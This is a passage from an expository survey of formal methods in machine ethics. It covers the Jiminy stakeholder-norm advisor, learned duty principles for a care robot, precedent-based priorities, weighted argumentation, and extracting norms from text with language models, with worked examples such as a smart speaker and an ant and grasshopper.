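Suppose the speaker overhears a religious argument in a country that bans blasphemy. One stakeholder's norms classify the conversation as blasphemy and another's don't. Liao and colleagues call this a normative conflict, because the stakeholders disagree about what the situation is. If one stakeholder's norms also require the speaker to alert the police and another's forbid this, there is a moral dilemma too, because the obligations conflict.

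A normative conflict can cause a moral dilemma, but it doesn't have to. Two stakeholders could disagree about whether the conversation is blasphemous but both want the speaker to stay out of it. A moral dilemma can also arise without a normative conflict, if everyone agrees that the conversation is blasphemous but only some want to call the police.

Formally, there is a dilemma if an obligation in one extension is contrary to another obligation in the same extension or a different one. Two norms with contrary conclusions are not enough, because a permission may have removed one of the obligations. If there is no dilemma, the advisor recommends every obligation that appears in at least one extension. It accepts classifications and permissions only if they appear in every extension.

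The advisor's main job is to resolve dilemmas. It may settle a normative conflict in doing so, but it can also leave one unresolved if the stakeholders' duties are compatible.

### The smart speaker

The speaker has picked up signs of a danger that could cost many lives. The stakeholders agree on four brute facts: the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data indicate a threat, and the manufacturer is registered in Norway. Their norms yield five arguments:

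| Name | Whose norm | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| *law* | the law | The manufacturer made the speaker, so it ought to comply with the law. |
| *privacy* | the user | The speaker collects data, so it ought to protect its users' privacy. |
| *report* | the user | There is a threat, so the speaker ought to report it to the authorities. |
| *collect* | the manufacturer | There is a threat, so the speaker ought to collect data without its users' permission. |
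| *business* | the manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business there. |

The law also requires anyone doing business in Norway to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. This norm doesn't apply yet, because the law's own norms don't establish that the manufacturer does business there.

The designer also has to list which conclusions conflict. Liao and colleagues let *privacy* and *law* attack each other, and likewise *privacy* and *collect*. Two further attacks go only one way: *collect* attacks *law*, and *privacy* attacks *report*. The advisor then has up to four stages for looking for an agreement, with these results:

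| Stage | Duties |
|---|---|
| each stakeholder alone | {law}, {privacy} and {collect} |
| all arguments merged | {collect, report} or {privacy} |
| all norms merged | {law, GDPR, report}, {collect, report} or {GDPR, privacy} |
| advisor's own rules added | {law, GDPR, report} |

When the advisor considers only the user's norms, *privacy* defeats *report*, because *privacy* attacks *report* and is not attacked in return. The speaker would therefore not report the threat, although the user supplied both norms and ranked neither above the other. The three stakeholders' duties all conflict with each other, so there are three dilemmas.

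The advisor next puts all the arguments into one graph. *Collect* defeats *law*, which can't defeat it in return. *Privacy* attacks *collect* but can't defend *law*, because *privacy* and *law* conflict. Only two dilemmas remain, but neither option includes the duty to comply with the law.

Merging the norms themselves lets a single argument use norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, which triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. This produces a sixth argument, that the speaker ought to comply with the GDPR, which neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. The new argument and *collect* attack each other, so the new argument can defend *law*. There are now three extensions and five dilemmas, and Liao and colleagues say that merging the norms has made the situation worse. It is worse by the number of dilemmas, but complying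 with the law is an option again, so that number seems a poor measure.

In another version of the example, merging the norms removes every dilemma. This version replaces the law's norm about the GDPR with a permission for anyone doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. The permission defeats *privacy*, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. Liao and colleagues also count the permission as defeating *collect*, which is harder to understand, since permission to ignore privacy would seem to help anyone who wants to collect data. Without that defeat, *collect* would survive and defeat *law* again.

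### Rules about whose norms prevail

If the dilemmas remain, the advisor applies its own norms, which rank the stakeholders according to the context. Liao and colleagues use three for the speaker:

- If the device collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer.
- If there is a threat, the law prevails over the user.
- If there is no threat, the user prevails over the law.

The speaker collects data and has found a threat, so the law prevails over the other two. *Law* now defeats *privacy* and *collect*, and the GDPR argument also defeats *collect*. Since *privacy* is defeated, no remaining argument defeats *report*. The advisor keeps an extension only if it is still an extension under the priorities it contains, and only {law, GDPR, report} meets this condition. The speaker should comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat. It does not protect its users' privacy or collect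 data without their permission.

The speaker complies with the GDPR but refuses to protect privacy, an odd combination that results from treating "comply with the law" and "protect privacy" as contraries. If we delete only that conflict, *law* and the GDPR argument still defeat *collect*, but no surviving argument defeats *privacy*, which in turn defeats *report*. The speaker then protects its users' privacy and doesn't report a danger to many lives. The decision to report therefore depends on an entry in the shared list of conflicts, which isn't part of any stakeholder's norms.

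The advisor doesn't have to use all four stages. For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders could accept the first recommendation free of dilemmas, so that the advisor favours some stakeholders over others only when it has to. A self-driving car has limited time to decide, but each stage adds arguments or defeats, and the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. The car could start with the simplest stage and improve its answer until it runs out of time. Alcaraz (2026) builds on Jiminy in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, but thinks that methods of this type often struggle in large, uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action aren't clear.

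### The earlier version, which compared values

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) broke ties by ranking values instead of stakeholders. In their example, a house with cameras and air-quality sensors detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

The law's norms support calling the police, which promotes legality and health. Under the parents' norms, the smoking is bad behaviour that the parents should hear about and deal with themselves, which promotes health, responsibility and autonomy. The manufacturer's norms count against reporting customers to the police, which promotes privacy and the customers' good. The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose isn't illegal, but the house has observed that the purpose is recreational.

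This leaves two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the house compares the sets of values that they promote, using this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customers' good, health. An order of single values doesn't determine how to compare sets of them, so the paper considers two principles:

- By the democratic principle, set X is at least as good as set Y if, for every value in Y, some value in X ranks at least as high.
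- By the elitist principle, X is at least as good as Y if Y contains some value that no value in X ranks below.

When all the values are ranked in a single order, applying the democratic principle means comparing the highest value in each set, and applying the elitist principle means comparing the lowest. Calling the police wins under the democratic principle because it promotes legality, the highest value. The elitist principle gives a tie because health is the lowest value in both sets.

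Under either principle, the extension against calling the police gains nothing from promoting five values instead of two. Mentioning their child's health even weakens the parents' case under the elitist principle. If they had appealed only to responsibility and autonomy, the lowest-ranked value on their side would have been the customers' good, which ranks above health, and the elitist principle would have favoured not calling the police.

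Liao and colleagues assumed that the house already had an ordering of values and described choosing this ordering as a challenge for future research. In the 2023 version, they avoided a global ordering of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one.

### Who writes the advisor's own rules?

Someone also has to write the rules that determine which stakeholder prevails in which context. Liao and colleagues assume that these rules are given and say that their source depends on the domain. They suggest that some could come from private international law, which determines which country's law applies to a cross-border inheritance or contract. But they note that each country has its own rules for such cases, whereas Jiminy has a single set for everyone. Whoever writes that set has more power than any of the stakeholders, and if the manufacturer writes it, the other stakeholders may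 see little point in submitting norms.

One of the three rules for the speaker puts users first when there is no threat. As written, this short rule lets a user's duty override any contrary legal duty whenever no catastrophe is in sight, even though it sounds like a sensible protection for people at home.

Liao and colleagues try to stop stakeholders from raising their own priority. Suppose the advisor has a rule that the manufacturer prevails over the user in an emergency. The manufacturer's norms classify a raised voice as an emergency, and the user's norms classify it as an ordinary quarrel. Without a safeguard, the manufacturer's classification could trigger the rule, and the rule could then make that classification prevail. Before applying any ranking, the advisor therefore considers only the facts, the classifications and its own rules. A set of arguments must be acceptable both at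 this stage and after the ranking is applied.

This works in Liao and colleagues' example because the rival classification attacks the self-serving one and isn't attacked in return. If the two classifications attack each other, each belongs to a preferred extension at the first check. Both can then pass the second check, one with the manufacturer in charge and one without, so the safeguard doesn't settle who decides.

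Liao and colleagues also mention a possible "off" switch that would let users disengage the advisor, so that it no longer constrains the machine at all. A user who lost the argument about privacy could then simply switch off the advisor, which would also remove the constraints it applies from the GDPR.

### Can a stakeholder gain by writing its norms strategically?

The 2019 paper points out that if the manufacturer and the legal system have to submit their norms first, a user who has read them can tailor their own norms to them, which may be an unfair advantage. It suggests investigating this problem with social choice theory, the study of voting and other methods of collective decision. In the later version, the stakeholders' norms are public so that others can object to them, and Liao and colleagues see the advisor's own rules as a second defence against bias.

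Their definitions nevertheless let a permission defeat a contrary obligation no matter who supplied the permission, and the advisor's own rules only rank arguments of the same kind. The manufacturer could therefore submit a norm that permits the device not to protect privacy if it collects data. This would defeat the user's argument as soon as the advisor merged the arguments, and no rule that users prevail over manufacturers could reverse it. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, whom Liao and colleagues cite on permissions, had in mind only that a lower authority can no longer prohibit what a higher authority has permitted, whereas Jiminy gives the same force to a permission from anyone.

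A stakeholder can also gain an advantage by using another stakeholder's norm. When the advisor compares two arguments, it ignores the stakeholders they have in common. If the user bases a duty on one of the manufacturer's classifications, the argument for that duty belongs to both the user and the manufacturer. That argument then outranks any argument for a contrary duty that uses only the manufacturer's norms, even if the advisor's rules put the manufacturer above the user.

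A stakeholder can also benefit from leaving a norm out. The duty to comply with the GDPR arises only because the manufacturer submitted the norm that registration counts as doing business. Without that norm, the law's norm would not have applied, although the general duty to comply with the law would still have prevailed. A careful legislator who noticed this gap would close it by supplying the classification itself.

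### What if there is still a tie?

The advisor's rules may leave several extensions with conflicting duties, or none at all. If no rule covers the stakeholders in dispute, their arguments remain equally strong. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor could then let the machine choose among all the available actions, which would give it the least guidance when the stakeholders disagree most.

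Alternatively, the advisor could pass on the duties from a group of compatible extensions that is as large as possible. But if two extensions contradict each other, each forms such a group on its own, and the advisor still has to pick one. Liao and colleagues say they can't provide a definitive answer, since it may depend on the machine and the situation. Their later summary proposes "ultimate defaults" for these cases, which people can specify beforehand because they know which situations the advisor covers. These defaults guarantee an answer, but somebody again has to choose them.

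### Letting the stakeholders argue

Another weakness, according to Pardo, van der Torre and Yu in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, is that stakeholders have no control over how the advisor uses their norms. The manufacturer in the speaker example might be annoyed that its statement about Norway is central to an argument against its own data collection. Pardo and colleagues propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which software representatives of the stakeholders, called avatars, try to persuade one another.

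An avatar can claim something, ask why, give a reason, concede a point or retract one. For example, the user's avatar might claim that the speaker ought to protect privacy. If the law's avatar asks why, the user's avatar replies that the speaker collects data, and the law's avatar can then challenge that reason or concede the claim. In the GDPR argument, the law's avatar would need to get the manufacturer's avatar to state that the manufacturer does business in Norway, and a shrewd avatar might avoid saying so. The machine could explain its decision by reporting which avatars convinced the others to withdraw their objections.

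The University of Luxembourg's project *A DJ for Machine Ethics* aims to develop this system between 2025 and 2028, with funding from the Luxembourg National Research Fund. The university plans to design a protocol for the dialogues, study the avatars' strategies and use language models to turn stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules. It will build demonstrators of the original Jiminy and the new one, and test them on case studies about autonomous cars and food recommendations. The project held its kick-off meeting in December 2025. Its publications page lists only the 2023 paper on the original advisor, so there is no dialogue system to evaluate yet.

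Research on political debates suggests one difficulty, which is that persuasive debaters may do less well under formal rules. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 debates held under a formal system by Henry Prakken that uses similar moves. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine configurations of three language models, including GPT-4o. People who compared excerpts found all nine configurations more persuasive than any of the students. When the formal rules decided the winner, the models did much worse and the students were competitive with them.

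These models are no longer among the strongest, and they debated British politics, not machines. The scoring matters more for Dialogue Jiminy. A debater won if the opponent conceded or retracted their original claim, and a debate that went on too long was a draw. A model that gave in easily would therefore lose even with good arguments, and one that never gave in could not lose. The designers of the avatars will face the same problem, because a manufacturer that can choose its avatar's strategy has little reason to let it concede.

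## Where do the norms, values and priorities come from?

The avatars in Dialogue Jiminy can argue only from norms they are given, and Bench-Capon's ant can use only the values on its map. In most of the examples so far, people wrote these norms and values by hand. Researchers have also learned them from judgements about particular cases, assigned numbers to the relevant facts, and tried to extract norms and arguments from text.

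| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing by hand | norms, values and a ranking | the same norms, values and ranking | whoever wrote them |
| decided cases | verdicts on particular cases | a principle or a partial ranking | whoever judged the cases and chose how to describe them |
| numbers | scores for the facts | a strength for each option | whoever set the scales |
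| text | documents or debates | rules, arguments and attacks | whoever checks the extraction, if anyone does |

### Values and norms written by hand

When people write a norm by hand, the program uses it unchanged. If the smart speaker reports a threat, its owner can find out that the duty to report came from the user's norms and that the advisor's own rules put the law first. It is just as easy to trace who is responsible for a ranking of values, but harder to say what the ranking means, because researchers don't agree on what a value is.

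Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles and found that authors often use the word "value" without defining it. Those who do define it mostly use something like "abstract principles that guide behaviour", which is broad enough to include habits unrelated to ethics, such as a chess player's habit of castling early.

Some of the articles use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values, which includes benevolence, security, conformity, power and hedonism. Many of these articles use only part of the list, although Schwartz's theory is largely about how the values support or oppose one another. For example, benevolence conflicts with power, while conformity and security may go together. Like Maslow's hierarchy, the theory describes what motivates people, so a designer who wants a considerate robot must still decide how low to rank power.

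The articles also differ in how they represent values. In Morgan and Wyner's classification, 36 articles treat values as objects, such as labels that an action promotes or demotes. Twelve use functions that assign a number to a state or an action, and four use numerical weights. A few articles appear in more than one group. Four don't represent values at all. One of these is about a program that allocates school places to improve equality. Its rules mention grades and disabilities but not equality, so they don't show how the program ranks equality against parental choice.

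Even within value-based argumentation, the word "value" covers several kinds of thing. Bench-Capon's values include fact as well as life and property, and the example of the farmer with the boat includes progress. People can reasonably disagree about how to rank life and property, but ranking property above fact would be an error, and progress is a planning device that nobody would defend as a moral good. The defeat rule treats all of them alike, so a stakeholder asked to rank a list of values needs to know which kind each one is.

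People may also rank the wrong things. Morgan and Wyner give the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges, perhaps for the taste. A program that stores only "apples above oranges" will choose a rotten apple over a good orange.

### A principle learned from pairs of actions

Many people find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general ranking. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson therefore ask ethicists for verdicts on cases and use a program to find a principle that fits those verdicts. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes the result for a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return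 to its post and wait for a task.

Each action gets a score for each of seven duties, from 2 if it strongly satisfies the duty to −2 if it strongly violates it. A decision tree derived from an ethicist's examples computes the scores from what the robot perceives.

To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each of the seven differences. If *w*(*d*) is the difference for duty *d* and *u*(*d*) is the minimum in clause *u*, the first action is preferable when some clause has *w*(*d*) ≥ *u*(*d*) for every duty.

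The program learns the clauses by inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that fit examples. It starts with minimums so low that any pair of actions meets them. It then raises selected minimums so that every pair the ethicists judged favourably still meets at least one clause, but no pair they judged the other way meets any. The learned principle has ten clauses.

Suppose the patient has refused medication after a reminder, and the robot has not yet given a warning. Should it warn the patient or return to its post?

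| Duty | Warn | Return | Difference | Minimum in clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| stay ready for use | 0 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| maximise good to the patient | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

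Every difference is at least its required minimum, so warning is preferable to returning. With the actions swapped, the differences are (0, −1, −2, 2, 0, 1, 0), which satisfy none of the ten clauses. Warning is also preferable to the other four actions, so the robot warns the patient.

The decision was close. If returning to its post had scored 2 for the patient's good instead of 1, that difference would have been −3, below the minimum, so no clause would have favoured either action.

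Clause 7 also contains a moral claim that the ethicists may not have intended. Scores run from −2 to 2, so a difference can't be lower than −4, and the clause's minimum of −4 for autonomy therefore sets no limit. This means a one-point advantage in preventing harm can justify any loss of autonomy, provided the action doesn't do too badly on the three duties whose minimums do set limits. The clause also ranks notifying the overseer above returning to the post, although notifying violates autonomy even more than a warning does.

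The principle agrees with every case used to train it, but that doesn't guarantee sensible verdicts on new ones. Suppose three actions differ only in readiness and the patient's good. Action A scores −2 for readiness and 2 for the patient's good, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 2 and 0. Under clause 4, A is preferable to B and B to C, but under clause 9, C is preferable to A. The principle therefore ranks the actions in a circle, and no clause supports the opposite preference for any pair. The robot may never encounter these scores, but the learning method doesn't rule them out.

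Liao and the Andersons rebuild the robot's reasoning as assumption-based argumentation, in which one argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other rests on. Here, each assumption is that the consequences of a particular action are acceptable. Under one rule, the robot should warn if the consequences of warning are acceptable. Under another, if the consequences of warning are acceptable, then by clause 7 the consequences of returning to the post are not.

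For the patient who refused medication, this produces ten arguments and one extension, which contains the argument for warning and one argument against each of notifying, charging and returning to the post. The program builds no arguments for reminding or engaging because they satisfy no duty in this situation. The verdict is the same as before, but the robot can now cite the clause that ruled out each alternative. With actions A, B and C, the arguments would attack one another in a cycle, and the robot would accept none of them.

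If the patient asks why clause 7 should decide the matter, the only further answer is that it fits the ethicists' verdicts. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons say they rely on cases where applied ethicists find the correct action clear. They also argue that machines should not act autonomously in domains where there is no consensus about how they should behave. This restriction is sensible, but ethicists who agree about the training cases, and so all approve of the warning, might still disagree about whether autonomy should count for as little as the clause allows.

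*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) also learns from decided cases, but it estimates a weight for each reason. A genetic algorithm tries many sets of weights, scores each by how well it reproduces the known verdicts, and keeps varying the better ones. Unlike an ordering of values, weights allow several small reasons together to outweigh a large one.

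The difficulty is that many sets of weights can fit the same cases. In one of their examples, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is looking at it. If the only known verdict is that her hunger outweighs the promise, the hunger and the promise could weigh 3 and 2, or 5 and 2. If the pleasure you would take in the cake also counts, with a weight of 2, and the weights simply add up, you should eat the cake under the first set but give it away under the second.

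### Priorities built from precedents

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose a method borrowed from the common law, where courts have to decide new cases consistently with earlier ones. It doesn't involve extracting a complete principle from the cases. In Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Canavotto describes how the method builds up a body of norms piecemeal from separate decisions, and suggests applying it to a robot childminder.

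The starting point is Horty's reason model of precedent. Suppose that on Monday Anna has finished her homework, which counts in favour of letting her watch a film, but it is nearly bedtime, which counts against. Her father lets her watch because she has finished her homework. His decision establishes the priority {homework} > {bedtime} and implies that homework together with any other reasons in favour also outweighs bedtime.

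A set of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one reason both above and below another. The robot may make any decision that doesn't introduce an inconsistency:

- On Tuesday the facts are the same, except that Anna's cousin is visiting, which is another point in favour. The robot has to allow the film. The only possible reason for refusing is bedtime, and refusing would imply that bedtime outweighs homework and the cousin together, and therefore homework alone.
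- On Wednesday the cousin has gone and Anna has a fever. The robot may refuse because of the fever, since her father has never ranked homework above that. It may also allow the film. But it may not refuse just because it is nearly bedtime.

Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2025) connect Horty's test to *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a case at least as strong as the precedent has to go the same way. Tuesday is an example of this, while Wednesday is an example of what lawyers call distinguishing a precedent. Nobody had to rank fevers against homework in advance, but once somebody has ranked them, the ranking applies to later cases.

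Somebody must still decide what to do on Wednesday, and whether a decision by the robot should count as a precedent. The order of the decisions also matters. If Anna's mother thinks bedtime should come first, she could have said so on Monday, but by Tuesday her husband's decision binds the robot. Parents usually have no hierarchy like the one that allows some courts to overrule others.

The problem gets worse if the robot learns from several families. Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, points out that parents from different families are very unlikely to agree on every situation, but most models of precedent assume that past decisions don't conflict. He also notes that the original model can only choose between two outcomes, as a court does between plaintiff and defendant. This isn't enough for picking the least bad of several options.

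According to Thölke, Canavotto and Horty envisage gathering the cases by observing people, or by using machine learning to extract facts from documents. But each case must include the reason for the decision as well as its outcome. Someone watching on Monday could see that Anna's father allowed the film, but not that he did so because of the homework. If several factors favoured allowing it, the safest conclusion would be that all of them together outweighed everything against it, which settles far fewer future cases than knowing the actual reason would.

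Researchers also disagree about which parts of a decision are binding. According to *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025), Bench-Capon and Atkinson hold that only decisions about the main issues in a case can constrain later ones, while Canavotto and Horty hold that intermediate findings can too. Suppose Anna's father had also decided that her yawning didn't mean she was tired. If that intermediate finding were binding, the robot would get more guidance from the same number of decisions, but the family would be committed to a finding that nobody had thought much about.

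### Weights on facts instead of principles

A designer could measure how much is at stake for autonomy and for a patient's welfare, instead of ranking the two. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches numbers to the facts of a situation and deliberately leaves the ethical principles unweighted. The principles are assumptions, so other arguments can attack them.

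In an example from Baldi and colleagues, a care robot brings medication to a patient who refuses it. Beneficence supports giving the medication because the patient's health is at risk, and autonomy supports not giving it because the patient refuses. The researchers give the risk a weight of 7 out of 10 and the refusal a weight of 9.

By default, a conclusion gets the lowest weight of the facts it depends on. Giving the medication depends on the risk, so it gets 7, and not giving it depends on the refusal, so it gets 9. Each option also attacks the principle behind the other. Giving medication to someone who refuses it attacks autonomy, and withholding it from someone at risk attacks beneficence. Each attack depends on both facts, so each has a weight of min(7, 9) = 7.

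The user then sets an inconsistency budget, which determines how strong an attack the program may ignore. With a budget of 0, there are two stable extensions. One contains beneficence and supports giving the medication, and the other contains autonomy and supports not giving it. A budget of 7 adds a third extension, in which the program ignores both attacks and accepts both principles. A budget of 7 is enough, rather than 14, because the default rule counts only the heaviest attack ignored. The robot can't use this third extension to decide, because it supports both giving the medication and not giving it.

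Baldi and colleagues therefore compare the weights of the two actions. Since 9 is greater than 7, they conclude that the system slightly recommends not giving the medication, though a human operator may override the recommendation.

In this example the attacks always have the same weight, because each takes the lower of the same two numbers, so they don't affect the recommendation. The recommendation depends on a direct comparison between the risk to the patient's health and the strength of the refusal, in which one point of risk counts as much as one point of reluctance. Leaving the principles unweighted therefore amounts to weighting autonomy and beneficence equally, on scales that somebody chose for other purposes.

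The result also depends on how risk is measured. Baldi and colleagues take their risk measure from an earlier system, which rated a patient with 90% severity and an 80% reduction in mental capacity at 95% risk. Their worked example has the same severity and mental capacity but assumes a risk of 0.7. With 0.95, the recommendation would be to give the medication. The patient's refusal also keeps its weight of 0.9, though one might expect it to count for less when mental capacity is severely reduced.

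Baldi and colleagues want their system to disentangle conflicts so that a person can decide them. It does that fairly well, because an operator can see both options and the numbers behind them. The danger is that a busy nurse will read "9 against 7" as a measurement of what is right.

A priority can also depend on a numerical threshold, which someone has to set. For agents that learn by trial and error, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* considers a rule that ranks not pushing a person off a bridge above carrying out a rescue, as long as some harmless action offers a good enough prospect of rescue.

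### Norms and arguments extracted from text

Formalising every rule in a traffic code by hand would be laborious. The Vienna research fund WWTF describes a project led by Agata Ciabattoni, John Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to formalise such large collections of norms automatically by combining language processing with logic and legal reasoning. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg plan to use language models to formalise stakeholders' norms for the Jiminy advisor and to translate its conclusions back into plain English. Neither description reports results.

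If the first translation at Luxembourg goes wrong, the second may hide the error. A stakeholder whose norm lost an exception in the first translation would receive a fluent explanation based on the wrong rule, and might reasonably assume that the advisor had simply outvoted them.

Some evidence comes from a related task, recovering the structure of a debate. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) took debates that researchers had already mapped as graphs of arguments that attack or support one another. They removed the links, gave four language models the list of arguments, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. In some versions the models also had to reconstruct the links. The debates came from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and an online encyclopedia of debates, and contained 325 arguments and 303 links in total.

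The F1 score for the reconstructed links combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of real links that the model found. A link counted as correct only if the model got both arguments and the label (attack or support) right. Giving the model three worked examples raised the average F1 from 0.31 to 0.71 for the encyclopedia debates and from 0.36 to 0.56 for the play.

The models did worse at ranking the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from a standard formula that uses the real links. The best average correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

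The models did worse on longer debates, and with simple instructions their results also depended on an argument's length and its position in the debate. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced these effects. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the links between them, the one model they tested usually did worse, which suggests that it relied partly on the order of the conversation. DeepSeek R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, did no better than the best of the other models on the play and worse than all of them on the encyclopedia debates.

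The four main models date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But an argumentation framework needs very accurate links. An encyclopedia debate in this study had about 12 links, so a model that finds 71% of them misses three or four, and it reports about as many that aren't there. In the case of Hal and Carla, missing just C's attack on B would change whether people who put property first think Hal was justified. The study also used debates, in which people state their arguments, whereas a norm in a traffic code may have exceptions that appear elsewhere in the document or aren't written down at all.

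A language model can also supply the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues mention the "argumentative" language models of Freedman and colleagues (2025), which build a graph from the model's own reasoning and leave the scoring to a formal method. Anyone can then check the scoring, but the arguments are still whatever the model produces.

### Does this only move the moral decision?

A sceptic could say that none of these methods makes a moral decision, since each seems to leave it to someone else. The care robot gets its principle from ethicists, who had already decided which duties exist and which actions are better. The childminder gets its priorities from Anna's father. Baldi and colleagues' system weights principles equally instead of ranking them, and a language model extracts norms that other people wrote.

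This is mostly right as a description, but it isn't obviously a criticism, since people also get most of their norms from parents, teachers and laws. Moving a decision can also improve it. An ethicist in an office has more time to consider a patient's refusal of medication than a nurse at the bedside, though the nurse knows the patient.

The better reply is that readers can inspect the decision. Liao and the Andersons print all ten clauses, so a reader can find that clause 7 sets no limit on the loss of autonomy and that some scores lead to a circle. Baldi and colleagues print their weights, so a reader can find that a different estimate of the risk reverses the advice. Such things would be much harder to find in a neural network trained on the same verdicts.

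But people can inspect only what someone has represented. The table of seven duties shows that warning the patient scores −1 for the patient's good, but not why, and it has no row for a duty that the ethicists forgot. A language model can produce a readable rule even when nobody can say how the model arrived at it. Checking that rule means comparing it with the original text, which is much of the work that the extraction was supposed to save.

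Inspection also does little good unless somebody can act on what they find. The patient who objects to clause 7 can't edit it, and changing one number by hand could make the principle contradict the ethicists' earlier judgments. The ethicists would have to add a case in which a small reduction in harm doesn't justify a large loss of autonomy, then retrain the robot.

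## What model of the world must the designer supply?

An ethicist who thinks the care robot gives autonomy too little weight can add a case, because autonomy is one of the robot's seven duties. If she thinks it should act differently when a patient refuses his medication as a joke, she has nowhere to enter that. Two cases that differ only in whether the patient is joking have the same scores, so the robot has to treat them alike. The other methods have similar limits, since each starts from a description that somebody wrote beforehand:

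| Formalism | Vocabulary | Actions | Effects of actions | Values or ranks | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAF | a finite list of whole arguments | none | none | a value for each argument | a list of attacks |
| AATS+V | a finite set of propositions | a list for each agent, with the states that allow each action | the state that follows each joint action | a label for each value on each move between states | found by putting the critical questions to the map |
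| ranked norms | a finite set of propositions and their negations | none, though a proposition can describe an action | none | a rank for each norm | a proposition and its negation |
| Jiminy advisor | a fixed set of propositions that all stakeholders share | options from the machine's planner | none | rules about which stakeholder prevails | a shared list of conflicting statements |

Where the table has "none", someone still has to work out the effects of actions. The VAF for the insulin case doesn't represent these effects, but Bench-Capon had to know that insulin would save Hal before he could write argument A. An AATS+V requires more from the designer, but it records the predictions behind the arguments, so a critic can check them for errors.

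Newer frameworks also begin this way. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) starts with fixed sets of agents, propositions and values. Each agent has a limit for each value and a score for how far each proposition promotes or violates that value. With five agents, 20 propositions and six values, that makes 600 scores. A proposition passes an agent's filter if it meets the limit for every value. A question mark in place of a score means indifference and always meets the limit. If the designer also entered question marks where nobody had considered a proposition's effect on a value, the proposition would pass on that value without having been assessed.

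### Search and rules depend on the same diagram

Bench-Capon argues that searching for the best consequences works only if the transition diagram contains every action that matters and each action leads where the diagram shows. Chess meets this condition because the rules fix the legal moves and their results, but an open network does not, because agents moving through it encounter others with unknown abilities and aims.

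This problem is different from uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know which of several outcomes will follow can give each one a probability. Bench-Capon also considers a proposal by Horty that avoids probabilities and counts an action as right unless some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. But both methods need a full list of the outcomes.

Even if an agent only follows rules and never looks at consequences, its designer needs the diagram to choose those rules. To choose rules for the ant and the grasshopper, Bench-Capon looks at a diagram of the whole community and finds the state in which everyone has played and nobody has food. He then forbids the action that leads there. If the diagram merges two importantly different states, agents who obey the rule may still reach a terrible state.

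A strict deontologist could reply that "do not kill" needs no diagram, because obeying it is right whatever happens. Bench-Capon answers that people don't accept blinkered rule-following from one another, and should accept it even less from a machine whose designer knew it would behave that way. Obeying the rule also requires the agent to know which of its actions kill.

A complete diagram can also leave out facts that matter to the decision. Bench-Capon imagines a chess program that can either force a draw or play on and lose against best play. Taking the draw is sensible in a single game. But if the program is playing for a team that needs a win, it ought to play on in case its opponent makes a mistake. A diagram of every legal move does not include the team's need for a win.

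### The grasshopper's gun

Bench-Capon's main example of an incomplete diagram is the grasshopper's gun. He borrows it from *The Magnificent Seven*, a 1960 western in which bandits plunder a village's harvest every year.

In the model that Bench-Capon and Modgil use, a state records whether the ant and the grasshopper are alive, how much food each has, and whether it is summer or winter. If the ant refuses to feed her, the map shows only that she starves. To add the gun, the designer would have to change almost every part of the map:

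- Φ needs a proposition that the grasshopper is armed.
- Her list of actions needs "shoot", and ρ has to restrict it to states in which she is armed.
- τ needs a result for two new joint actions, one in which he refuses and she shoots, and one in which he gives and she shoots.
- δ needs labels for the new moves, including a − for the ant's life.

Without these changes, an ant that searches the map assigns no probability at all to being shot. Horty's test fails in the same way. If refusing has better results than giving in every state on the map, because it discourages idleness, then giving counts as wrong. Giving is no longer wrong if the designer adds a state in which she is armed and will shoot him if he refuses, because neither action is then better in every state. But the designer would have to add that state before she arrives for it to help the ant.

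The ant who uses value-based argumentation can survive because the grasshopper can give him an argument that his map can't generate. Suppose he starts with two arguments that attack each other:

- R: refuse, because she chose to be idle. (justice)
- F: feed her, because otherwise she will starve. (her life)

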